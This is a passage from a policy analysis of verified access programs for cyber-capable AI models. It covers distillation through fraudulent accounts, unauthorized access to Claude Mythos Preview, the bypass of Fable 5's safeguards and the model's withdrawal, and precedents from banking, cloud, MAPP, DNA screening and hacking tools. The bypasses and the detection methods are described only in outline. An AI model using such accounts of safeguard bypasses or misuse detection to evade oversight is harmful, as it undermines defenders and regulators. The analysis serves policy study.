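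Fraudulent accounts are a different problem because the deception starts at sign-up. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 such accounts to copy Claude's abilities. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through services that resell it. They collected more than 16 million exchanges, about 13 million of them for MiniMax.

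The campaigns averaged only about 700 exchanges per account, which could pass for one programmer's ordinary use. Anthropic found them by looking across accounts for repeated prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic competes with the three companies it accuses, so it has an interest in the accusation, but it says technical records and, in some cases, other firms' observations support the claim.

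Requiring a government ID and a live selfie for every account would have made it much harder to open 24,000 accounts. Anthropic responded with stricter verification for educational accounts, startups and security research programs, the routes it said people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. A program meant to help defenders can therefore attract people who only want access.

Removing security knowledge from Claude would not have stopped the copying, because the companies mainly wanted its skill in reasoning, programming and using software tools. It would have kept some attack knowledge out of the answers they collected. But the results for Opus 5 suggest that copying Claude's programming skill might also transfer some hacking skill.

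### Accounts after approval

An identity check establishes who opened an account, but a reseller lets other people use it. Anthropic found one resale network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy its models with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

Hardware keys protect an honest owner from a thief who has only a password. They don't stop an owner who wants to share access, and they don't protect programs that connect with an API key. Owners who lose their hardware keys can also be locked out. OpenAI makes people who recover an account with a saved recovery key wait 48 hours, and its support staff can't shorten the process. The delay gives the real owner time to notice an attempted takeover, but an incident responder who loses a hardware key on Friday evening may be without the account until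 Sunday.

Logs help a developer find misuse that no single request reveals. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, partly so that it could study attempts to bypass the filters. But finding misuse in logs takes time. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banning accounts as it identified them. At its busiest, the attack involved thousands of requests, often several per second, so an attacker can do a lot before being banned. Anthropic's logs also cover only Claude, and an attacker may be using several models.

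Revoking access to an account doesn't recover stolen data or an exploit that the model has already written. It also achieves little if the banned person can open another account. This may be the best argument for identity checks, because a developer that knows who was behind an account can ban the person as well as the account.

None of these cases involves an approved security tester who turned to crime. Identity checks and hardware keys wouldn't stop such a person, so the developer would have to rely on monitoring.

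### Vetted organizations and their contractors

On the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a small group from a private online chat gained access to Claude Mythos Preview. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. The group combined this person's access with leaked information about Anthropic's practices to find the model. It reportedly used Mythos regularly, but not for cyberattacks, and it still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

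Stricter checks on the partner companies would not have helped, because the group came in through a supplier. Requiring each user to sign in as a named, approved person before the model answered probably would have helped. Checking only the contractor's identity would have helped less, since the contractor apparently had some legitimate access. Removing the model's security knowledge would have made the break-in nearly worthless to a hacker, but it would also have defeated the purpose of Glasswing.

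David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. For example, suppose 40 companies each let 75 employees use a model, and each employee independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking access within a year. The chance that at least one of the 3,000 does so is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. Anthropic's current limit of 75 users for Red Team Access reduces the risk at each organization, but the total risk grows as more organizations join.

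Another dispute concerned SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, which joined Glasswing with Anthropic's approval in June 2026. Shortly afterward, the White House asked Anthropic to remove the company over alleged ties to China. Anthropic complied immediately, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom employed seven people in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024. The concern was mainly about its parent, SK Group, whose other companies have large businesses in China. SK Telecom denies having ties to China.

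No published evidence shows that SK Telecom misused Mythos. Anthropic and the government disagreed about which business connections should disqualify an organization. A stricter identity check wouldn't have resolved this, because Anthropic already knew who its customer was. SK hynix, a chipmaker in the same group, had received access in the same expansion.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The SK Telecom dispute had already strained relations when Anthropic released Fable 5. The timeline below draws on Anthropic's statements and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). All times are US Eastern.

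| Date in June and July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 11 | Amazon tells senior officials that its researchers have bypassed Fable's safeguards |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an order barring all foreign nationals from both models |
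| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| June 26 | The government lets a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the order |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

#### What each side said

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the bypass amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, recalling models over such narrow findings would stop nearly all new releases.

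Anthropic later said that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask.

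According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks argued that a bypass of the barrier between the public and Mythos's hacking capabilities was serious almost by definition. Before the order, the National Security Agency had reviewed the problem and concluded that users could remove Fable's guardrails, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026).

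Anthropic and the government also disagree about what happened before the order. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, while an official complains that the company released it knowing someone could bypass its safeguards.

Officials may also have feared that China already had access. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using Amazon's bypass, although Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks about the bypass.

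Anthropic judged the bypass mainly by what it had produced, while the government focused on what it might lead to. Anthropic has the better evidence on what the bypass produced, even though it ran the comparison itself. The government's worry also had some support. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute bypassed Fable's safeguards for single questions within hours, and after two more days could sometimes get it to take several harmful steps in a row. The testers called this substantial progress toward a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of hacking skills. Anthropic said nobody had achieved one, but admitted that someone probably would.

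#### Why Anthropic couldn't exclude foreigners one by one

The order covered foreign nationals both inside the United States and abroad, including those who worked for Anthropic. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners in the United States and shut out Americans abroad. The identity documents that Anthropic accepts for other purposes would not have been enough either, because a driver's license doesn't normally prove citizenship.

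Many people also use Claude without their own account. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that such a rule can cover programs that send requests automatically and tools with a model built in. Suppose an American hospital has software that sends its security alerts to Fable. Anthropic can see that the request came from the hospital, but not that the analyst reading the answer is Canadian. To follow the rule user by user, the hospital would have to check the citizenship of its employees and contractors and control which tools each person could use.

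heise online's *Anthropic* adds that filtering users by nationality is hard to reconcile with data protection. A record of every user's citizenship would be sensitive, and Anthropic would have had to build it for hundreds of millions of people. It could more easily do this for the much smaller number of Mythos users, but not in a few hours.

#### What might have prevented it

Stricter identity checks would not have stopped the bypass, because Anthropic already knew Amazon as an investor and partner. Better account security would not have helped either, because nobody had stolen an account. Citizenship records might have let Anthropic keep some American customers online, but foreign defenders would still have lost the model. British politicians said that hospitals in Britain had been using Fable.

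If Anthropic had thoroughly removed the security knowledge, bypassing the access controls would have exposed little. Leaving security tasks out of training would not have been enough, because Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained that way, still found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same exploit demonstration.

A clearer rule for judging bypasses might have prevented the general shutdown. After the dispute, Anthropic began working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their draft scores a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on how much it adds to existing tools. The government might score it higher, so the framework would help most if an independent body did the scoring.

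The restored models remained subject to conditions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

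### OpenAI's verification error

OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologized and invited them to apply again under the current requirements, but didn't promise to restore their access. OpenAI has not explained on its support page what the fault was or how many people it affected. The fault may have let some people through without a proper check, since OpenAI asked these users to verify their identities again.

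If so, the same error first weakened safety and then hurt honest users. OpenAI had reason to recheck the accounts, but it could have treated users differently according to risk, for example by giving those with a clean record a few days to verify again before they lost access. Any impostor among them would have kept the extra help for longer, but only at the lower of OpenAI's two tiers.

A more reliable identity check would have prevented this failure, but stronger account security would not have. Stricter security requirements can cause more lockouts. Individuals can lose their Daybreak approval if their account no longer has a qualifying hardware key, and buying a new key doesn't automatically restore the approval. Under capability removal, these defenders would have had no approval to lose, but they would never have had the extra help.

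### Why nobody knows how many attackers get through

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This figure doesn't show how many offending accounts went undetected, which would be about 90 if Anthropic caught 90% of them and nearly 7,500 if it caught 10%. A rise in bans could mean either more attackers or better detection. The figure also covers accounts of every kind, so it doesn't show how often criminals obtain verified access.

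Published cases don't provide a rate either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, Anthropic says these are its most notable and novel cases and aren't typical. Successful evasion is also the misuse least likely to appear in such a report. When Bloomberg revealed the group's access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests the company may not have discovered the group on its own.

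This leaves no reliable estimate of *e*, the term in the break-even calculation for the share of attackers' use that gets past the gate. Developers could learn something about it by hiring testers to apply with false credentials and, if approved, to imitate misuse in a closed test environment. The staff who review applications and logs wouldn't know which cases were tests.

Even if the developer caught every one of 60 independent attempts, the true success rate of such attempts could still be as high as about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would be far below the break-even point of 0.3 in the earlier example, but it would apply only to attackers who behaved like the testers. A state-sponsored group may have more time, money and convincing documents than any tester a developer hires.

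## What identity checks achieved in other fields

AI developers have run verified access programs for less than a year, but banks have identified their customers for decades. Microsoft has given vetted companies advance details of flaws since 2008, and sellers of synthetic DNA and hacking tools also choose their customers. These industries have learned a lot about how checks fail and who pays for them, but much less about how many wrongdoers the checks stop.

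### Banks and criminal money

In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records that investigators could use. Banks resisted a further duty, customer due diligence, which means finding out who a customer is and what the account is for. Congress imposed it after the September 11, 2001 attacks (Judge and Kashyap, *Anti-Money Laundering*, 2024). Banks must also report suspicious activity to the Treasury, and their regulators check whether they do. Companies that transfer money without being banks have similar duties but much weaker supervision, so stricter rules for banks can push criminals toward them.

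Investigators find these records useful. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed more than 5,000 staff at six law enforcement agencies, and 72% of those who replied had used the reports in existing investigations. Criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax agency, say the main suspect had a related filing in over 83% of the cases they recommended for prosecution. That figure is weaker evidence because banks also file a report on any cash transaction above $10,000, so a suspect could have a filing that did nothing to start or help the case.

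The system looks much worse when judged by how much criminal money it intercepts. Judge and Kashyap cite a United Nations estimate of 0.2% and a Europol estimate of 1.1%, the highest they found. The Europol figure is the share that courts in the European Union finally confiscated from 2010 to 2014. Police had provisionally seized twice as much, according to the Irish Examiner's *Europol report shows €2.4bn out of €110bn criminal assets frozen*. Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion* reports a later EU estimate that put seizures at between 2.2% and 4.4%. The range is wide because the seizures, about €4 billion, were compared with criminal proceeds estimated at between €92 billion and €188 billion.

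Identity checks may also work even when they intercept little criminal money. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) argues that anti-money laundering (AML) rules work mainly by raising criminals' costs. Suppose a drug dealer with $1 million in cash can't open an account and pays a launderer $150,000 to get the money into a bank. The dealer has lost 15% even though the police have seized nothing. If such costs are high enough, some people will choose other work.

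The argument is sensible but hard to test. In *Money Laundering*, Levi and Reuter (2006) found only anecdotes about how anti-money-laundering rules affected the prices launderers charged or offenders' willingness to commit crimes. Their data weakly suggested that the rules had not suppressed crime much, though the rules did help investigators and prosecutors. In 2024, Judge and Kashyap still could not measure deterrence.

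The banking figures measure how much money the authorities recover after a crime. In the break-even calculation, *e* is the share of attackers' use that gets through the checks, and nobody has measured the equivalent for banks. The figures therefore don't show that 99% of attackers would get past an AI developer's checks.

#### Who pays

A survey by LexisNexis, which sells compliance services, put the worldwide cost of complying with financial crime rules at $274 billion in 2022. That figure covers more than customer checks. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) concludes that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover from criminals. That comparison leaves out the value of any crime the rules prevent, which would have to be very large to close the gap.

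Honest customers also lose accounts. The GAO estimated in 2018 that about 80% of banks along the US border with Mexico limited or refused accounts for customers in categories with a high risk of money laundering, because such customers drew closer scrutiny from regulators. Businesses that handle a lot of cash or send money abroad can fall into these categories without doing anything wrong. A bank risks a fine if it keeps a criminal customer but loses little if it closes an honest one's account, so it has good reason to be too strict.

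The same incentive may explain some of the growth in suspicious activity reports, from just over 60,000 in 1996 to 3.6 million in 2022. Judge and Kashyap can't tell how much of the growth reflects better detection and how much comes from banks reporting harmless activity to protect themselves. They cite limited evidence that the volume may now be counterproductive. An AI developer whose classifiers flag too much would have a similar problem, because its reviewers would have to find the real attackers among the false alarms.

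The records are also sensitive. In 2020 journalists obtained more than 2,500 documents from the Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, most of them reports of suspicious activity. The leak exposed the people named in the documents and revealed serious gaps in the checks at five of the world's largest banks.

#### Companies with hidden owners

A criminal who can't open an account in their own name may do so through a company. The Panama Papers, a leak of more than 11 million documents from a law firm in 2016, showed how common shell companies were and how often people misused them. Congress responded in 2021 by ordering FinCEN to build a database of companies' real owners. But in August 2026 the Treasury permanently exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners, according to *Distance from the Truth* (2026), a paper on how payment firms assess merchants.

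Banks themselves still have to identify the owners of many corporate customers. In February, FinCEN let them stop repeating this check each time a customer opens another account, unless they have reason to doubt the earlier answer. This saves honest companies some paperwork.

A hostile government could own an American company without appearing in the federal database. An AI developer that accepts a business registration as evidence would therefore have to ask who owns the company and find its own way to check the answer.

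### Cloud companies and foreign customers

In January 2024, the US government proposed extending identity checks to companies that rent out computing power. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) describes how foreign hackers rent American servers, use them in an attack and quickly move to new ones. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are, so investigators can't get a name even with a legal order. The proposal was meant partly to help trace hackers after an attack, as Wybitul expects cheap identity checks to do for AI models.

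Cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of each foreign customer and of anyone who owned at least a quarter of a corporate customer. They would have recorded names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and kept the records for two years after the account closed. American customers would have been exempt, but in practice companies would have had to ask every customer in order to establish who was American.

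Under the proposal, cloud companies would also have reported any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, for example by finding vulnerabilities.

The department put the cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mostly because it's uncertain how many companies sell such services, with estimates between 25 and 1,837. The department assumed that checking each new account would take 20 minutes and that each company would have no more than 1,000 new accounts a year. The limit of 1,000 seems low for the four large companies that dominate the market. The department couldn't quantify the benefits.

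When the department asked for views in 2021, most respondents who discussed identity checks supported them in general. Some, however, thought skilled hackers would avoid identification, leaving honest customers with most of the inconvenience. The department considered exempting small companies but decided that attackers would use them as a way in. The i2Coalition, an industry group whose members are mostly small or medium-sized, responded in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024).

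#### A rule that never took effect

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the presidential order behind the rule's reports on AI training. A March 2026 government notice on govinfo still lists the older order behind the rule's identity checks, so the department could revive that part, but there are no results to evaluate until it does.

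A U.S. rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows the center will provide a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the government had held for years that renting out computing power remotely was not an export. Suppliers and data centers now have to know where a customer's ultimate parent company is based.

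The threshold is high, at roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company can't avoid it by spreading the work over linked data centers, because their capacity counts together. The rule may slow a Chinese company that wants to train a leading model, but a hacker who rents a few servers to break into a hospital's network falls far below the threshold.

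#### Large customers and small requests

Researchers proposed identity checks for large cloud customers before the department did. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommended checks only above a high level of computing power, because monitoring everybody would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. Such a threshold works for training, since few customers can afford to train large models and those who do need the machines for a long time. *Beyond Training* points out that people who only use a model send huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software. Access to a hosted security model is closer to this kind of use than to training.

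*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a cloud customer refused by one company can split the work among several others or take it to another country. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics consider identity checks on cloud customers incompatible with privacy rules.

### Microsoft's early warnings

Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft tells selected security companies about flaws shortly before it publishes the patches. A patch gives attackers clues about the flaw it fixes, and the early notice gives the companies time to update their products to block attacks on customers who haven't installed the patch yet. A member might receive a technical description, signs of an attack to look for and sometimes a proof of concept.

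Applicants must sell products that actively protect Microsoft's customers, sign a nondisclosure agreement and show that they can keep the information safe. They must also disclose any duty to report flaws to others. Companies that make penetration-testing tools can't join, even if their work is legal. Current members fall into four tiers, which Microsoft describes as follows.

| Tier | Notice before the patch | Members |
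|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | New partners and companies that must by law report flaws to others |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Partners with a good record and no such duty |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced partners that share data on threats |
| Validate | Invitation only | Highly trusted partners that test Microsoft's guidance |

Microsoft checks what members do with the information. Members send feedback ten days after each monthly release, and after 30 days they report which flaws they built protections for and what those protections detected. Microsoft can suspend or expel members that fall short. These reports could show how many attacks the program stops, but Microsoft's description of the program gives no such figure. Microsoft's claim that early notice protects customers is plausible, since a defense that is ready on patch day is better than one that arrives a week later, but the claim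 comes from the company that runs the program.

#### The suspected leaks

In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPTech, from the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) for breaching its nondisclosure agreement. A more serious suspicion arose in July 2025, that a leak from MAPP had helped hackers attack SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization. A researcher had demonstrated the main flaw at a contest in Berlin in May, and Microsoft released a patch on July 8. The attackers began probing servers on July 7, hours after some MAPP members had received the details, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*.

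The victims included hospitals and the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. Microsoft attributed many of the attacks to groups linked to China and began investigating whether a member had leaked the information. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) counted at least 19 Chinese companies among about 100 members.

The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove a leak. The attackers may have found the flaw themselves or learned of it after the contest in Berlin. A leak also can't explain the whole campaign, because the first patch was faulty. ProPublica reports that hackers could bypass it, so even promptly patched servers remained at risk.

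#### Less information, later

In August 2025, Microsoft stopped giving proof-of-concept code to members in countries where companies must report flaws to the government. These members now receive only a general written description, according to *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025). Under the current rules, they get it just six hours ahead.

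This restriction is well designed because it addresses members' possible legal duty to report flaws as well as the risk of dishonesty. If China's two-day deadline for vendors to report flaws also applied to what a MAPP member learned, Microsoft would publish the patch long before the report was due. A dishonest member could still pass the description to hackers within minutes, but the hackers would have only a few hours before the patch came out and no working code to start from.

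The drawback is that honest Chinese security companies and their customers get protection later because of their country's laws. Incident responders who don't qualify as members are also worse off, because the separate program Microsoft offers them includes data on harmful web addresses and legitimate Microsoft files but not the early details.

An identity check wouldn't have prevented any of this, because Microsoft knew which companies it was dealing with. As with SK Telecom's access to Claude Mythos, the dispute was about whether a known organization's ties to a government made it too risky.

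### Synthetic DNA

Laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. Someone could use this service to assemble a dangerous virus, so many suppliers compare the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This resembles an AI developer's use of a safety classifier together with account checks.

The sequence check has gaps. In 2006 a journalist at *The Guardian* had a short, slightly altered piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. Suppliers later agreed to screen longer sequences, but a buyer can order short pieces and join them. In 2023, researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, tried to buy disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Each fragment was harmless alone. Splitting an order among suppliers is much like splitting an attack into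 harmless-looking questions for an AI model, except that no single supplier sees all the parts.

The MIT test is better evidence on the sequence check than on the customer check. The buyers were real scientists, so a supplier that looked them up might reasonably have approved them. A better test of customer checks would use buyers with invented laboratories, just as a test of AI developers' application reviews would use false credentials.

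In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported another gap: AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software no longer recognized them, even though the new versions might still be poisonous. After software makers issued a fix, the programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work, according to computer predictions. The team didn't make the toxins.

American guidance recommends that DNA suppliers screen both orders and customers but doesn't require it. In 2024 the White House tried to make screening more common by telling federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. This policy came from the same presidential order as the cloud reports on AI training. In May 2025, after revoking that order, President Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the policy, and they missed the deadline. Careful suppliers pay experts to review suspicious orders, while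 competitors that don't screen can charge less. Labs can also make short strands of DNA on their own machines, which suppliers' checks don't cover, just as Anthropic's checks don't cover open-weight models.

### Penetration-testing software

Penetration testers use a program called Cobalt Strike to control the machines they have broken into, as a real intruder would. Its owner, the security company Fortra, vets buyers before selling them a license. Criminals avoided this vetting by removing the license check from copies of the program and passing them on. In 2023 Microsoft linked ransomware groups that used such copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations in over 19 countries.

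The vetting may well have kept criminals from buying Cobalt Strike, but they could by then use pirated copies instead. In 2023, Fortra, Microsoft and a healthcare security group obtained a US court order that let them shut down servers running these copies. A police operation in 2024 identified 690 internet addresses linked to criminal use and got 593 taken down within a week.

Fortra said in 2025 that the number of unauthorized copies it observed had fallen by 80% in two years. The company has an interest in reporting a large drop, and it may have missed some copies. Even if the figure is right, some criminals may have switched to other tools, including free ones. The effort probably made attacks harder to carry out, much as AML rules may make laundering more expensive, but no published figure shows that it reduced the number of victims.

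The developer of Brute Ratel, a rival product, also vets buyers, and its vetting failed in ways more relevant to AI model access. In 2022 hackers used a license that the developer said a customer's disgruntled employee had leaked. The developer traced and revoked it. The security firm AdvIntel said that former members of the Conti ransomware gang were also setting up fake American companies to pass the vetting. Requiring a business registration would not have stopped them, and a background check might not have stopped the employee.

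#### Export controls and their exemptions

Governments have tried to control such tools too. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls, added software for creating or operating "intrusion software" to its control list. Its members were mainly worried about companies selling surveillance tools to repressive governments, but the wording was so broad that it seemed to cover a researcher explaining a new exploit to a foreign colleague.

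When the United States proposed to adopt the controls in 2015, security companies and researchers objected strongly. They pointed out that a license might take weeks, while a flaw under attack must be fixed within days. The US government renegotiated the controls with the group, and in 2017 the members exempted the exchange of technical information for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. A US rule with these exemptions took effect in 2022. It also lets companies export many of the controlled tools without a license, unless the buyer is a government in certain countries or the seller has reason to expect that the tool will be used in an unauthorized attack.

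These exemptions apply to an activity, so a researcher doesn't need a certificate or an employer to qualify. An AI developer could similarly leave the most clearly defensive tasks open to everyone, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with code review. This is harder with exploits, because a model can't easily distinguish users who intend to report the flaw to the software's maintainers from those who don't.

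As with the other precedents, there is little evidence of how export controls affected attackers. Criminals don't apply for export licenses, and they can download pirated tools from anywhere. The drawbacks were clearer, because researchers and companies spent years arguing about rules that threatened ordinary defensive work.

### How closely these cases resemble a hosted model

A hosted model differs from most of these products in how much control the supplier keeps after approving a customer.

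| Field | What the customer gets | What the supplier can see afterward | What the supplier can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | An account | Transactions through that bank | The account, but not money already sent |
| Cloud computing | Rented machines | Billing and patterns of use, but often not the work itself | The machines |
| Synthetic DNA | A physical product | Nothing | Nothing |
| MAPP | Details of a flaw | Members' own reports | Future notices |
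| Penetration-testing software | A program | Little | Sometimes a license, but not a pirated copy |
| Hosted AI model | Answers and work by the model | Requests and answers, if it keeps logs | Future use, but not an exploit already written |

The failures of identity checks for Cobalt Strike and synthetic DNA are poor predictors of what will happen with a hosted model. Criminals copied Cobalt Strike because its buyers received the program itself. Nobody can copy Claude Mythos that way without stealing its weights. If someone stole them, or if a developer published a model with full security knowledge, the history of Cobalt Strike would be a very good guide to what would happen next.

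The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) is the closest in subject to verified AI access, because its members receive the same kind of information that a model produces when it finds a flaw. An AI developer has more control than Microsoft because it can watch the work as it happens and stop it, but an approved user can leak a model's findings as easily as a MAPP member can leak Microsoft's. The most useful precedent may be Microsoft's decision to give riskier members less information and less advance notice, which let it continue the program without trusting all members equally.

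Banking is the best comparison for scale and for continuous monitoring. An AI developer may see more than a bank does, because a request for an exploit reveals more about its purpose than a $5,000 payment does. But laws support banks' monitoring. Customers who split deposits to avoid reports commit a crime, and regulators can punish a bank that ignores this. An attacker who splits a task across several AI accounts may break only the developer's terms until the attack begins.

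Banking also suggests that checks can become stricter for years without anyone learning whether they work. The authorities count reports and seizures, but not the crimes the checks prevented or the honest customers who lost their accounts. AI developers could avoid repeating this by recording from the start how many legitimate applicants they reject. Otherwise, they will have the same incentive as banks to turn away anyone whose background is unusual or hard to check.

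## Independent researchers and others left outside

People whose backgrounds are hard to check find a large share of software flaws. In Mosk's data, individuals credited without an affiliation found 52.6% of disclosed vulnerabilities. Security firms, universities and other organizations found 16.5%, and vendors credited their own teams with 4.0%. The remaining 27.0% have no credited finder in any source.

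Vendors probably find more than 4.0% of flaws, because a company has no outside finder to credit when its own staff find one. Mosk counted 7,186 flaws that vendors listed in their own advisories without crediting anyone. Another 11,742 were Linux kernel flaws whose fixes name no reporter, which usually means a kernel developer found them. Counting both groups as found internally raises the vendors' share to 14.7% and cuts the unknown share to 16.3%.

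The flaws also differ in importance, and many are in small web applications or plugins for the website software WordPress. But the Glasswing firms make some of the most widely used software, and even there, individuals found 34.4% of the flaws published before the launch, while the firms' own teams found 13.3%. Shutting out independent researchers could therefore leave flaws in major products undiscovered, in addition to being unfair.

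### What outside researchers did after Glasswing

Independent researchers didn't receive Mythos Preview, so those who searched Microsoft's or Apple's code had to compete with company staff who had it. To see how they responded, Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who had found at least one flaw published in 2024 and didn't work for a Glasswing firm.

Mosk measured each researcher's exposure as the share of the flaws they found in 2024 that affected Glasswing firms. Someone who found six flaws that year, three of them in Google's products, has an exposure of 0.5. The average was 0.14, and 981 researchers were above 0.5. Mosk then counted the flaws each researcher found every month from January 2025 to September 2026, including months with none, so the data would show people giving up. Mosk used an earlier year to measure exposure because someone who has an exceptionally good year with Google's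 code will usually find less there afterward, regardless of what Anthropic does.

The table compares a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code with one who hadn't worked on it at all. The figures are converted from Mosk's estimates.

| Outcome after the launch | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Flaws found in Glasswing firms' code | −57% |
| Flaws found in other code outside China | About 2.4 times as many |
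| Flaws found in Chinese firms' code | Almost 10 times as many, but from very few researchers |
| All flaws found | +63%, significant only at the 10% level |
| Chance of finding anything in a given month | No detectable change |

Most of these people find flaws only occasionally. Before the launch, the 981 most exposed researchers averaged about one flaw every ten months, so the 57% fall means one fewer flaw per researcher in Glasswing firms' code every two years. Based on the same averages, the increase in other code outside China would replace only about two-thirds of that loss, which is a reason to doubt the estimated rise in total output.

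The finding on activity is imprecise too. The most exposed researchers found something in about 7% of months, but the data are also consistent with that rate having fallen by more than a quarter. A mass exit is unlikely, but some researchers may have stopped.

The 57% is also a relative figure, since outsiders as a whole reported more flaws to Glasswing firms after the launch. Flaws found only by people who had no credits in 2024 quadrupled, while flaws with at least one finder credited that year doubled. Researchers who had specialized in this code therefore did worse relative to other outsiders, many of them new. Some of the decline may have begun before Glasswing, because the specialists' advantage was already shrinking during 2025.

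### Useful redirection and lost income

Mosk thinks the move to other code extended the benefit beyond the companies with access. Smaller vendors got more attention from skilled people, and they probably needed it more than Microsoft did.

The large vendors may now be missing flaws that outsiders would have found, though. Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, argues that companies that all use the same models will have the same blind spots. Sprague runs HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, and so has an interest in the argument. But Sophos, a security company that pays bounties, similarly says in *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* that outsiders test products in configurations that its own staff can't fully reproduce. Mosk's data can't show whether the specialists who moved would have found flaws that Mythos Preview missed. A vendor could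 test this by paying outsiders to search code that the model had already searched.

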